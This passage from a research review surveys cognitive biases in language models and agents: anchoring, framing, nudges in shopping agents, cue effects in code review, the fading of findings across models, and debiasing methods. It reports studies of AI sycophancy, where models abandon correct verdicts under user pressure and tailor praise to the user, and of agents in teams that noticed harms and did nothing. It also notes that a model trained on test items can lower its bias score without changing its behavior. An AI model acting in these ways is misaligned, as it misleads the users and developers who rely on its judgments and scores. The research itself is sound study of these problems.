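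This fits a result from Barkett and colleagues. The two models they tested escalated less often when a model had sole authority to decide, although they still escalated in nearly half of trials.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not measure a standard bias score either. They did test the same model doing the same task alone, which is a much closer test than any vignette, but the result did not predict how the team would behave. A small gap on one task also did not predict a small gap on the other. Making one programmer responsible for safety raised the teams' average score on the sepsis task by 26 points with the same model, and a score for the model alone cannot reflect that improvement.

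### A preference for inaction

Some agents in these teams noticed a harm and did nothing about it. Psychologists test for a similar tendency called omission bias, which is preferring harm caused by doing nothing to equal or smaller harm caused by acting. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested four models and 285 people on moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models favored inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

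The researchers also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, but the version without that training and the version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. The chatbot training may therefore have introduced these biases.

These dilemmas are themselves bias tests, and Cheung and colleagues did not compare the scores with anything the models did as agents. A general preference for inaction also would not explain Srinivasan and colleagues' results, because the same model intervened more often when it worked alone.

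On Malberg and colleagues' test of status-quo bias, the models on average favored change in managers' decisions, whereas Cheung and colleagues' models were more likely than people to recommend keeping things as they were. Both studies tested GPT-4o. Status-quo bias and omission bias are not quite the same, and Malberg and colleagues' figure is an average across models that may not apply to GPT-4o. Even so, a developer could not safely use one score to predict the other.

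### Defaults, suggestions and shelf position

Agents that shop for people see pages designed to influence choices. A nudge is a change in how options appear that steers people without removing an option or changing its price much. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents, running on six models, in a simulated online grocery store. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. The store preselected one of the products in some trials and labeled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in others.

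| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the target product without a nudge | 50% | about 50% |
| Kept the preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Chose the product with the satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

The researchers also had the models count letters in words, a task on which quick answers tend to be wrong, as they do on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Reasoning raised accuracy from 80.3 to 99.3 percent. A higher score on this test therefore accompanied less influence from defaults but slightly more from the label. Defaults also influenced smaller models more, while the label influenced larger ones more, so ranking the models by their susceptibility to one nudge would not match ranking them by their susceptibility to the other.

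These choices may not have been mistakes. The user had expressed no preference, and customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose one carton of milk over another. Gigerenzer judges a habit by how well it works in the world, a standard that *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* also discusses. By that standard, a nudge is a problem only if following it leaves the user worse off.

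*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight older models in a game where they earned points, so it could measure how good their decisions were. The models chose between baskets of prizes and could spend points to see what was inside. When the game offered a default basket, people chose it 88 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini nearly always did. Accepting the default was usually a good decision. GPT-4o mini earned about 143 points without a default and 180 with one, while people earned 175 with one.

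Suggestions of a randomly chosen basket were more harmful. When one appeared at the start, people took it 37 percent of the time and the models between 62 and 99 percent. People earned 172 points in these games, but no model averaged more than 159. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o had matched people's 171 points. The models' readiness to accept what the page offered therefore helped them in one game and hurt them in the other. A tester could not predict the loss from a score for susceptibility to nudges without also knowing how good the suggested options were.

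In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents eight products in two rows of four, shuffled at random so that position carried no information about the products. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over any other product by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models differed in which columns they preferred. All else being equal, they also avoided products marked as sponsored and favored ones with the store's endorsement.

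Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. An order-effect test from a bias benchmark might show that a model is sensitive to position, but which seller benefits depends on which position the model prefers, and that preference can change with an update.

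None of the three studies compared agents' choices with scores on a separate set of bias tests. Halimeh and colleagues note that a bias in a single text answer may not persist when an agent has to read a page, plan and act.

### Cues in code review

Software companies use models to check code for security flaws. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different descriptions. The C and C++ set contained 435 flawed pieces of code and 435 harmless counterparts. To test for a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person affects judgments of their work, they attributed the code to a senior security engineer in some prompts and to a newly hired junior developer in others. In a second type of prompt, they stressed either the benefit of recognizing safe code or the harm of missing a flaw. In a third, they told the models that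 an automated analysis had marked the code as safe or vulnerable.

The table gives results for four of the models. Each figure is the share of real flaws the model flagged when the description was alarming minus the share it flagged when the description was reassuring, in percentage points.

| Model | Author | Benefit or cost | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
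| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |

False alarms rose and fell by about as much as correct warnings, so the descriptions changed how willing the models were to flag code but not how well they could tell flawed code from safe code. The junior developer's name led Claude to flag 12 flaws it otherwise missed and to miss 15 it otherwise flagged. These effects nearly canceled out, so Claude's figure of −0.7 understates the name's influence.

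The framing result is less clearly a bias, because the two versions of the prompt emphasize different risks. One includes a warning about false alarms, and the other includes a warning about security breaches. A careful reviewer who learns that missed flaws are very harmful should flag more code.

Other research has found less influence. *Trusting the Tool (2026)*, a study of models that audit code, cites a 100-sample experiment in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models.

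Shahriar and colleagues measured halo, framing and anchoring effects in the safety task itself, without a separate bias test. Across the eight models, their published figures for the framing and anchoring effects in the C and C++ code correlate at about 0.02, so the size of one effect in a model barely predicts the size of the other.

Two versions of the same bias agree only a little better. The researchers also tried a milder anchor, a statement that the code had passed or failed its checks before merging. Its effect correlates at about 0.35 with that of the explicit verdict (95 percent interval −0.47 to 0.85). The explicit verdict's effect in C and C++ correlates at about 0.98 with its effect in Java (interval 0.89 to above 0.99). The same correlation between languages is 0.96 for the security engineer and the junior developer, but only 0.28 for the benefit and cost statements. In this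 small sample, two of the three scores carried over almost perfectly to new code when the wording of the cue stayed the same, but most of the agreement disappeared when the anchor was reworded.

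## Whether the biases can be removed, and what changes with them

Rewording the anchor changed its effect in Shahriar and colleagues' code reviews, so training a model to disregard one wording might do little to reduce the effect of another.

Some biases may need no special training to remove them, because they fade as developers release better models. If all biases faded this way, bias tests would soon have little to measure. But a bias that is easy to remove may have nothing to do with safety. Much of the research tests only whether the bias goes away, not whether any other behavior changes with it.

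### Which findings have faded

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in effect size by model release date and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less remained.

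In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55 percent of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou used the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, but some other models still invented them.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
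| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, judges' preference for longer answers, susceptibility to jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven choice of "random" numbers |

Most of the expired findings are failures on tasks with a right answer, while those that lasted mostly concern preferences and judgments. Cognitive biases include both kinds. The conjunction fallacy is a mistake models can learn to avoid, and Avena and colleagues found that recent models no longer make the errors in the classic tests. A manager's budget has no correct size, so an anchoring effect on it may behave more like a preference and last longer. This is only a tendency, because seven of the ten findings about models as judges or reviewers, which mostly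 concern preferences, also weakened or expired.

Removing one failure can leave a related one in place, as has happened with sycophancy. Models now rarely abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, but they adapt their praise to the user's preference more than they used to. This fits with what Vennemeyer and colleagues found, that false agreement and flattery have largely separate mechanisms inside a model. If reducing false agreement did not reduce flattery, reducing anchoring alone is unlikely to reduce either.

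Some of the fading may have little to do with general progress. Widely cited findings tend to be dramatic, and dramatic results usually shrink when someone repeats the experiment, even if nothing else has changed. Developers also hear about famous failures and can train against them. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, begins its list of such claims with models' inability to count the r's in "strawberry." A model that now counts them correctly may have improved at counting, or its developer may have fixed that particular failure. An effect can also disappear from the overall trend while remaining strong in individual models, so a buyer would still have to test the specific model.

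Slow publication adds to the problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications comparing language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the comparison appeared online. In 2026, 69 percent of the comparisons covered models at least a year old. Queen and Zou found that most of their 50 effects had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. A bias score in a new paper may therefore describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

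### The same biases in newer models

Malberg and colleagues' benchmark scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Kraishan gave 30 of the benchmark's items, five for each of six biases, to seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. The experiment took 12,350 requests. The table shows the average signed scores. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

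| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Models with a score in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | 7 of 7 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 7 of 7 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | 7 of 7 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 7 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 7 of 7 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | 6 of 7 |

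Of the six biases tested, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, and it did so consistently, averaging 1.89 standard deviations above zero. Four of the others went in the opposite direction in every model, but only the anchoring and framing results were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

The framing result is surprising because Malberg and colleagues' 20 older models averaged +0.41. Kraishan suggests that training on human ratings may have pushed newer models past neutral. Parikh found a similar reversal between older and newer models in how they respond to the tag "right?" A developer who trains against a bias can therefore end up with the opposite one.

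The choice of items could also explain the difference. All seven models answered the same five framing items, so an unusual set of items could have pushed them all in the same direction. This weakens Kraishan's argument that chance in selecting items would not produce the same direction in all seven. Running the newer models on the benchmark's full set of 1,000 framing tests would settle whether the choice of items explains the difference. The negative score for loss aversion may not reflect an error, because a decision-maker who maximizes the average payoff would produce the same reversal on these items.

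Kraishan mainly tested whether reasoning reduces bias. Many psychologists attribute anchoring and framing effects in people to quick, intuitive judgment, which slower thinking can correct. If models worked the same way, they would show less bias when they reasoned for longer. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning version, or with the same model with reasoning turned off. In all four model families, the reasoning model had a slightly higher average magnitude of bias. The overall difference was 0.031 (*p* = .157), with a 95 percent interval from −0.010 to 0.074.

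That result is evidence against a useful reduction in bias, though not good evidence that reasoning increases it. Without reasoning, the average magnitude of bias was between 0.24 and 0.29 in the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Even at the favorable end of the interval, reasoning would lower that average by only 0.01.

However, the models did not reason for very long. Kraishan requested limits of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), but Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen model mostly used between 1,000 and 1,600, whatever the limit. The results therefore provide little evidence about an agent that reasons for an hour.

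Other research on reasoning and anchoring is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites two studies in which reasoning models anchored less, one of them on price negotiations. It cites a third in which stronger GPT models still anchored despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the number.

### Instructions and answer formats

The simplest way to reduce a bias is to tell the model to avoid it. *CogBias* tested this on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

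| Type of bias | Measure | Change with a debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the first option in a list | Independence from position | +40.5 points |
| Stereotyping | Accuracy | +5.9 points |
| Order effects when comparing two answers | Independence from position | −0.9 points |
| Anchoring, sunk cost and other judgment biases | Agreement with the control answer | −4.4 points |

The large improvement in the first row depends on an odd measure of independence. A model gets a perfect score of 1 if it picks the first option half of the time. Because many questions have more than two options, a model that chose at random would pick the first only 36.8 percent of the time and score about 0.74. A model that still favored the first option could therefore score higher than one with no preference.

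The instruction may have lowered accuracy on judgment biases without making the models more biased. The study counts an answer as accurate if it matches the model's answer to the control prompt, which did not include the instruction. An instruction to be careful could lead a model to choose a smaller budget with or without an anchor, and the study would count that change as an error. Adding the same instruction to the control prompt would separate its general effect from its effect on the bias.

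The three models also ranked differently on different biases. Qwen's answers shifted least on the judgment items, but its choices between two answers depended most on their order. A developer would therefore have to know which bias matters for the job before choosing a model to debias.

Kraishan tried a more specific instruction, asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell on all five items, but by only 0.015 on average (*p* = .057), about a tenth of the original effect. Even if the improvement is real, the models still anchored substantially.

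*Multi-Estimate Elicitation* tested another inexpensive method. People's estimates sometimes become more accurate when they guess several times and average the guesses, so the study asked models for five estimates with a weight for each. One item described Tomasz, who hikes every weekend and keeps a list of the birds he has seen, and asked how likely he is to be a truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2 percent when asked for a single answer, and 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent when asked for five, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent. Averaging helps people when their guesses contain different errors, but a model that writes five estimates in one reply may spread them around the single answer it would have given.

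The researcher planned 45 tests of the method in advance, covering anchoring, hindsight, base rates, conjunctions and default options. Eleven confirmed an effect in a particular direction. Only one of these effects exceeded the study's minimum for a meaningful effect, and it was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised three measures of error by between 2.1 and 3.9 percentage points, while using the weights to calculate the average changed those measures by less than 0.1 points.

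A bias measure can improve while answers get worse. In another experiment, models that had to answer on a scale with fewer steps repeated a percentage from the prompt much less often, but their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. The study does not establish whether the models copied less or could no longer give the same number. If a prompt mentions 87 percent and the scale offers only multiples of ten, a model that copies the number will answer 90, and a test that counts only exact matches will miss the copying.

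Some methods did work on problems with a known solution. When the prompt told models to break a base-rate problem into short arithmetic steps, their errors nearly disappeared. This doesn't work for decisions with no correct answer, such as the size of a budget. For those, a company might do better to delete irrelevant numbers from the prompt, but someone first has to decide which numbers are irrelevant.

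### Where the biases arise in training

Instructions in a prompt don't change the model itself. To remove a bias permanently, a developer has to know which stage of training produces it. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of these two stages in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*.

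The researchers used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose biases had developed differently after fine-tuning. The certainty effect in the table is a tendency to prefer a sure outcome more than its value justifies. They scored belief bias, the influence of a conclusion's believability, separately for valid and invalid arguments.

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
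| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The researchers then swapped the instruction data, fine-tuning each model on its own data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model. Models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data, the opposite of what would be expected if the instruction data caused the biases. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

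Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main cause of the biases. But before fine-tuning, the models scored close to zero on the three biases in the table. The researchers suggest that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that becomes visible once a model learns to follow instructions. That would also fit Cheung and colleagues' finding that a strong preference for inaction appeared only in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1.

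The experiment used instruction data written to make models helpful, not to reduce bias, so it does not show whether a developer could remove these biases by fine-tuning. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and pretraining text, any of which could explain why their biases differ.

Sycophancy develops in a more complicated way. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. In one of its 240 moral scenarios, a person puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable." They then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

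In most of the models, this tendency appeared before post-training, although many researchers attribute sycophancy to post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the increase in changed verdicts grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, soon after the developers added instructions to the pretraining text. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until fine-tuning, then grew from 10 to 27 points. Post-training sometimes raised the final level and sometimes lowered it, by a median of 11 points.

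The particular questions on which a model gives way mostly depend on post-training. To measure this, Huang and Cai predicted how far the released model would give way on each question. They made one prediction from an earlier version's answers without pressure, and another that also used the pattern of its responses to pressure. The measure is

*I* = 1 − (error when the prediction uses the pattern) / (error when it does not)

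A value of 1 means the earlier version's pattern perfectly predicts the released model's, and 0 means it does not improve the prediction. The comparison covered six released models that shared pretraining with others, using the moral scenarios in which the user stated an opposing opinion. The pretrained version scored at most 0.15, and the version from the last main stage of the released model's own post-training scored between 0.85 and 0.98. A related model with the same pretraining but different post-training scored at most 0.44.

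These results seem to conflict with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who found that pretraining mattered more, but that team compared patterns across 32 biases, while Huang and Cai compared individual questions within a single behavior. Pretraining could give two models the same overall tendency to follow a user, and post-training could then determine which subjects trigger it.

If anchoring works the same way, a developer might retrain a model, find the same average anchoring score as before, and miss that the model now anchors on medical doses instead of marketing budgets. Huang and Cai did not measure anchoring, so this is only an inference from sycophancy. Still, it suggests that a developer who tries to remove a bias should compare results on each item as well as the average.

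### Steering inside the model

Steering offers a way to reduce a bias without retraining. In *CogBias*, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a bias. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activations to get a vector *v*, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered test questions:

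*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

Here *h* is the model's original activation and α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32 percent.

| Type of bias | Reduction, average of both models | Cost to Qwen on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, sunk cost and other judgment biases | 27.9% | 19.0 points |
| Order effects and other effects of presentation | 28.4% | 10.8 points |
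| Stereotyping | 29.7% | 0.3 points |
| Picking the first option | 26.0% | 1.1 points |

The performance losses are averages across 25 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, safety and other abilities. Llama lost less than one point on average. Qwen needed much stronger steering for the first two types of bias, and its scores fell much further. A developer would hardly accept a loss of 19 points on other tasks to remove about a quarter of a model's anchoring.

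The researchers also steered the model with vectors calculated from a different type of bias. On a scale where the unsteered model scores 0.5, such a vector lowered the score by 0.13, compared with 0.14 for a vector from the same type. At first sight, this is evidence for the general sensitivity that supporters of bias scores propose, because a change aimed at stereotyping would also reduce anchoring.

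However, the calculated vectors reduced bias by only 1.6 percent more than random vectors did. If nearly any disturbance has the same effect, the transfer between types of bias does not show that they share a cause. A disturbance might weaken the influence of every detail in the prompt, including details the model should use. Qwen's losses fit this explanation, but Llama's small losses do not.

The way the researchers chose the settings may also exaggerate the reduction. They tried 93 settings in each model (31 strengths at each of three depths), using 100 questions per type of bias. With 100 questions, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about five points, so the best of 93 results would look somewhat better than average even if steering did nothing. Testing the chosen settings on new questions would give a fairer estimate.

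### Whether removing one bias changes anything else

A stronger test of transfer is to train a model against one bias and then measure others. In 2024, James Chua and colleagues reported doing this with a method called bias-augmented consistency training. The model first answers a question without a biasing feature, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The researchers then train it to give the same reasoning when the feature is present. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo only against the suggested-answer bias. Biased reasoning fell by 86 percent on new tasks with that bias, and by an average of 37 percent on biases absent from the training.

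That result supports limited transfer. The model learned something more general than "ignore the user's suggestion," but more than half of the effect of the other biases remained. Many of those biases also resembled the trained one in pushing the model toward a particular wrong answer to a question that had a right one. A model could learn to resist such pushes and still anchor on a budget.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later reduced both sycophancy and jailbreaks with consistency training. They trained the models on those failures directly, so the results show that the method can improve safety, but not that removing anchoring or framing effects would. A developer who can train against a safety failure itself needs another reason to train against a cognitive bias, such as protection against failures that nobody has thought to train on.

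Training people against biases has had somewhat similar results. Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that one session with a training game reduced several biases by roughly a third, and much of the improvement remained two months later. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues then tested whether training affects decisions. They trained graduate students against confirmation bias, some before and some after an unannounced business case modeled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Students trained before the case were 29 percent less likely than those trained afterward to choose the inferior solution, which fitted their initial hypothesis.

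This is closer to the causal evidence that supporters need, because the students did not know that the case tested their training. But confirmation bias favored the inferior solution, so the result shows only that people can apply a lesson about one bias to a realistic decision involving the same bias. It does not show whether they became better calibrated or harder to manipulate. A student can also recall the principle and apply it deliberately, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a model toward whatever reduces its errors on the training examples, which may be much narrower than the principle.

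### How a score can fall without a change in behavior

The narrowness of fine-tuning becomes a serious problem if a developer trains on the test items themselves. The anchor in Malberg and colleagues' test always appears in the same question about the manager's intentions. A model can get a bias score of zero by learning to disregard that question, without learning to disregard an inflated price in a supplier's email or an old estimate in a project log. Testing the model on new scenarios from the same template would not reveal this, because they contain the same question. Unlike ordinary contamination, this problem can affect scores on items the model has never seen.

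*CogBias* reports a small example of this kind of shortcut. In an early version of the experiment, only one prompt in each pair included a debiasing instruction. A simple classifier could tell from a model's activations which prompt the model had read, with over 99 percent accuracy. The researchers found that the classifier had detected the instruction rather than the bias, so they redesigned the prompts. Training can reward the same shortcut in a language model, because recognizing a familiar sentence is easier than judging which information deserves weight.

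A model can also lower its score by responding less to everything. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* includes a design that could detect this. It presents the same high and low numbers in two ways, as the output of a random-number generator and as figures from a reliable source. For each presentation, it calculates

anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

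An index of 0 means the numbers had no effect, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the numbers. Suppose the true value is 300 and the numbers are 450 and 200. If a model estimates 330 and 270 after seeing the numbers from a random source, its index is about 0.25. If it estimates 400 and 230 after seeing them from a reliable source, its index is about 0.68. The difference of 0.43 measures how much more weight the model gives to a reliable source than to a random one.

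Successful training would lower the first index and leave the second largely unchanged. If both fell to zero, the model would have stopped using good evidence. A low second index can also mean that the model already knows the true value and so has good reason to ignore both sources.

Researchers could test whether removing anchoring improves safety by training several copies of a model to resist it and training other copies for the same time on unrelated data. They would first check that anchoring had fallen on newly worded items, then compare the two groups' calibration, resistance to pressure and decisions as agents. Using several copies matters because Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores varied with the random seed, slightly more than factual knowledge did.

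Such an experiment would avoid the shortage of independent models that limits correlational studies. If the untrained model abandons a correct answer in 20 percent of conversations, researchers would need about 900 conversations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 15 percent, and somewhat more to allow for differences between copies. They could run that many with little compute on a small open model, but would have to repeat the experiment on larger models before assuming the result applies to them.
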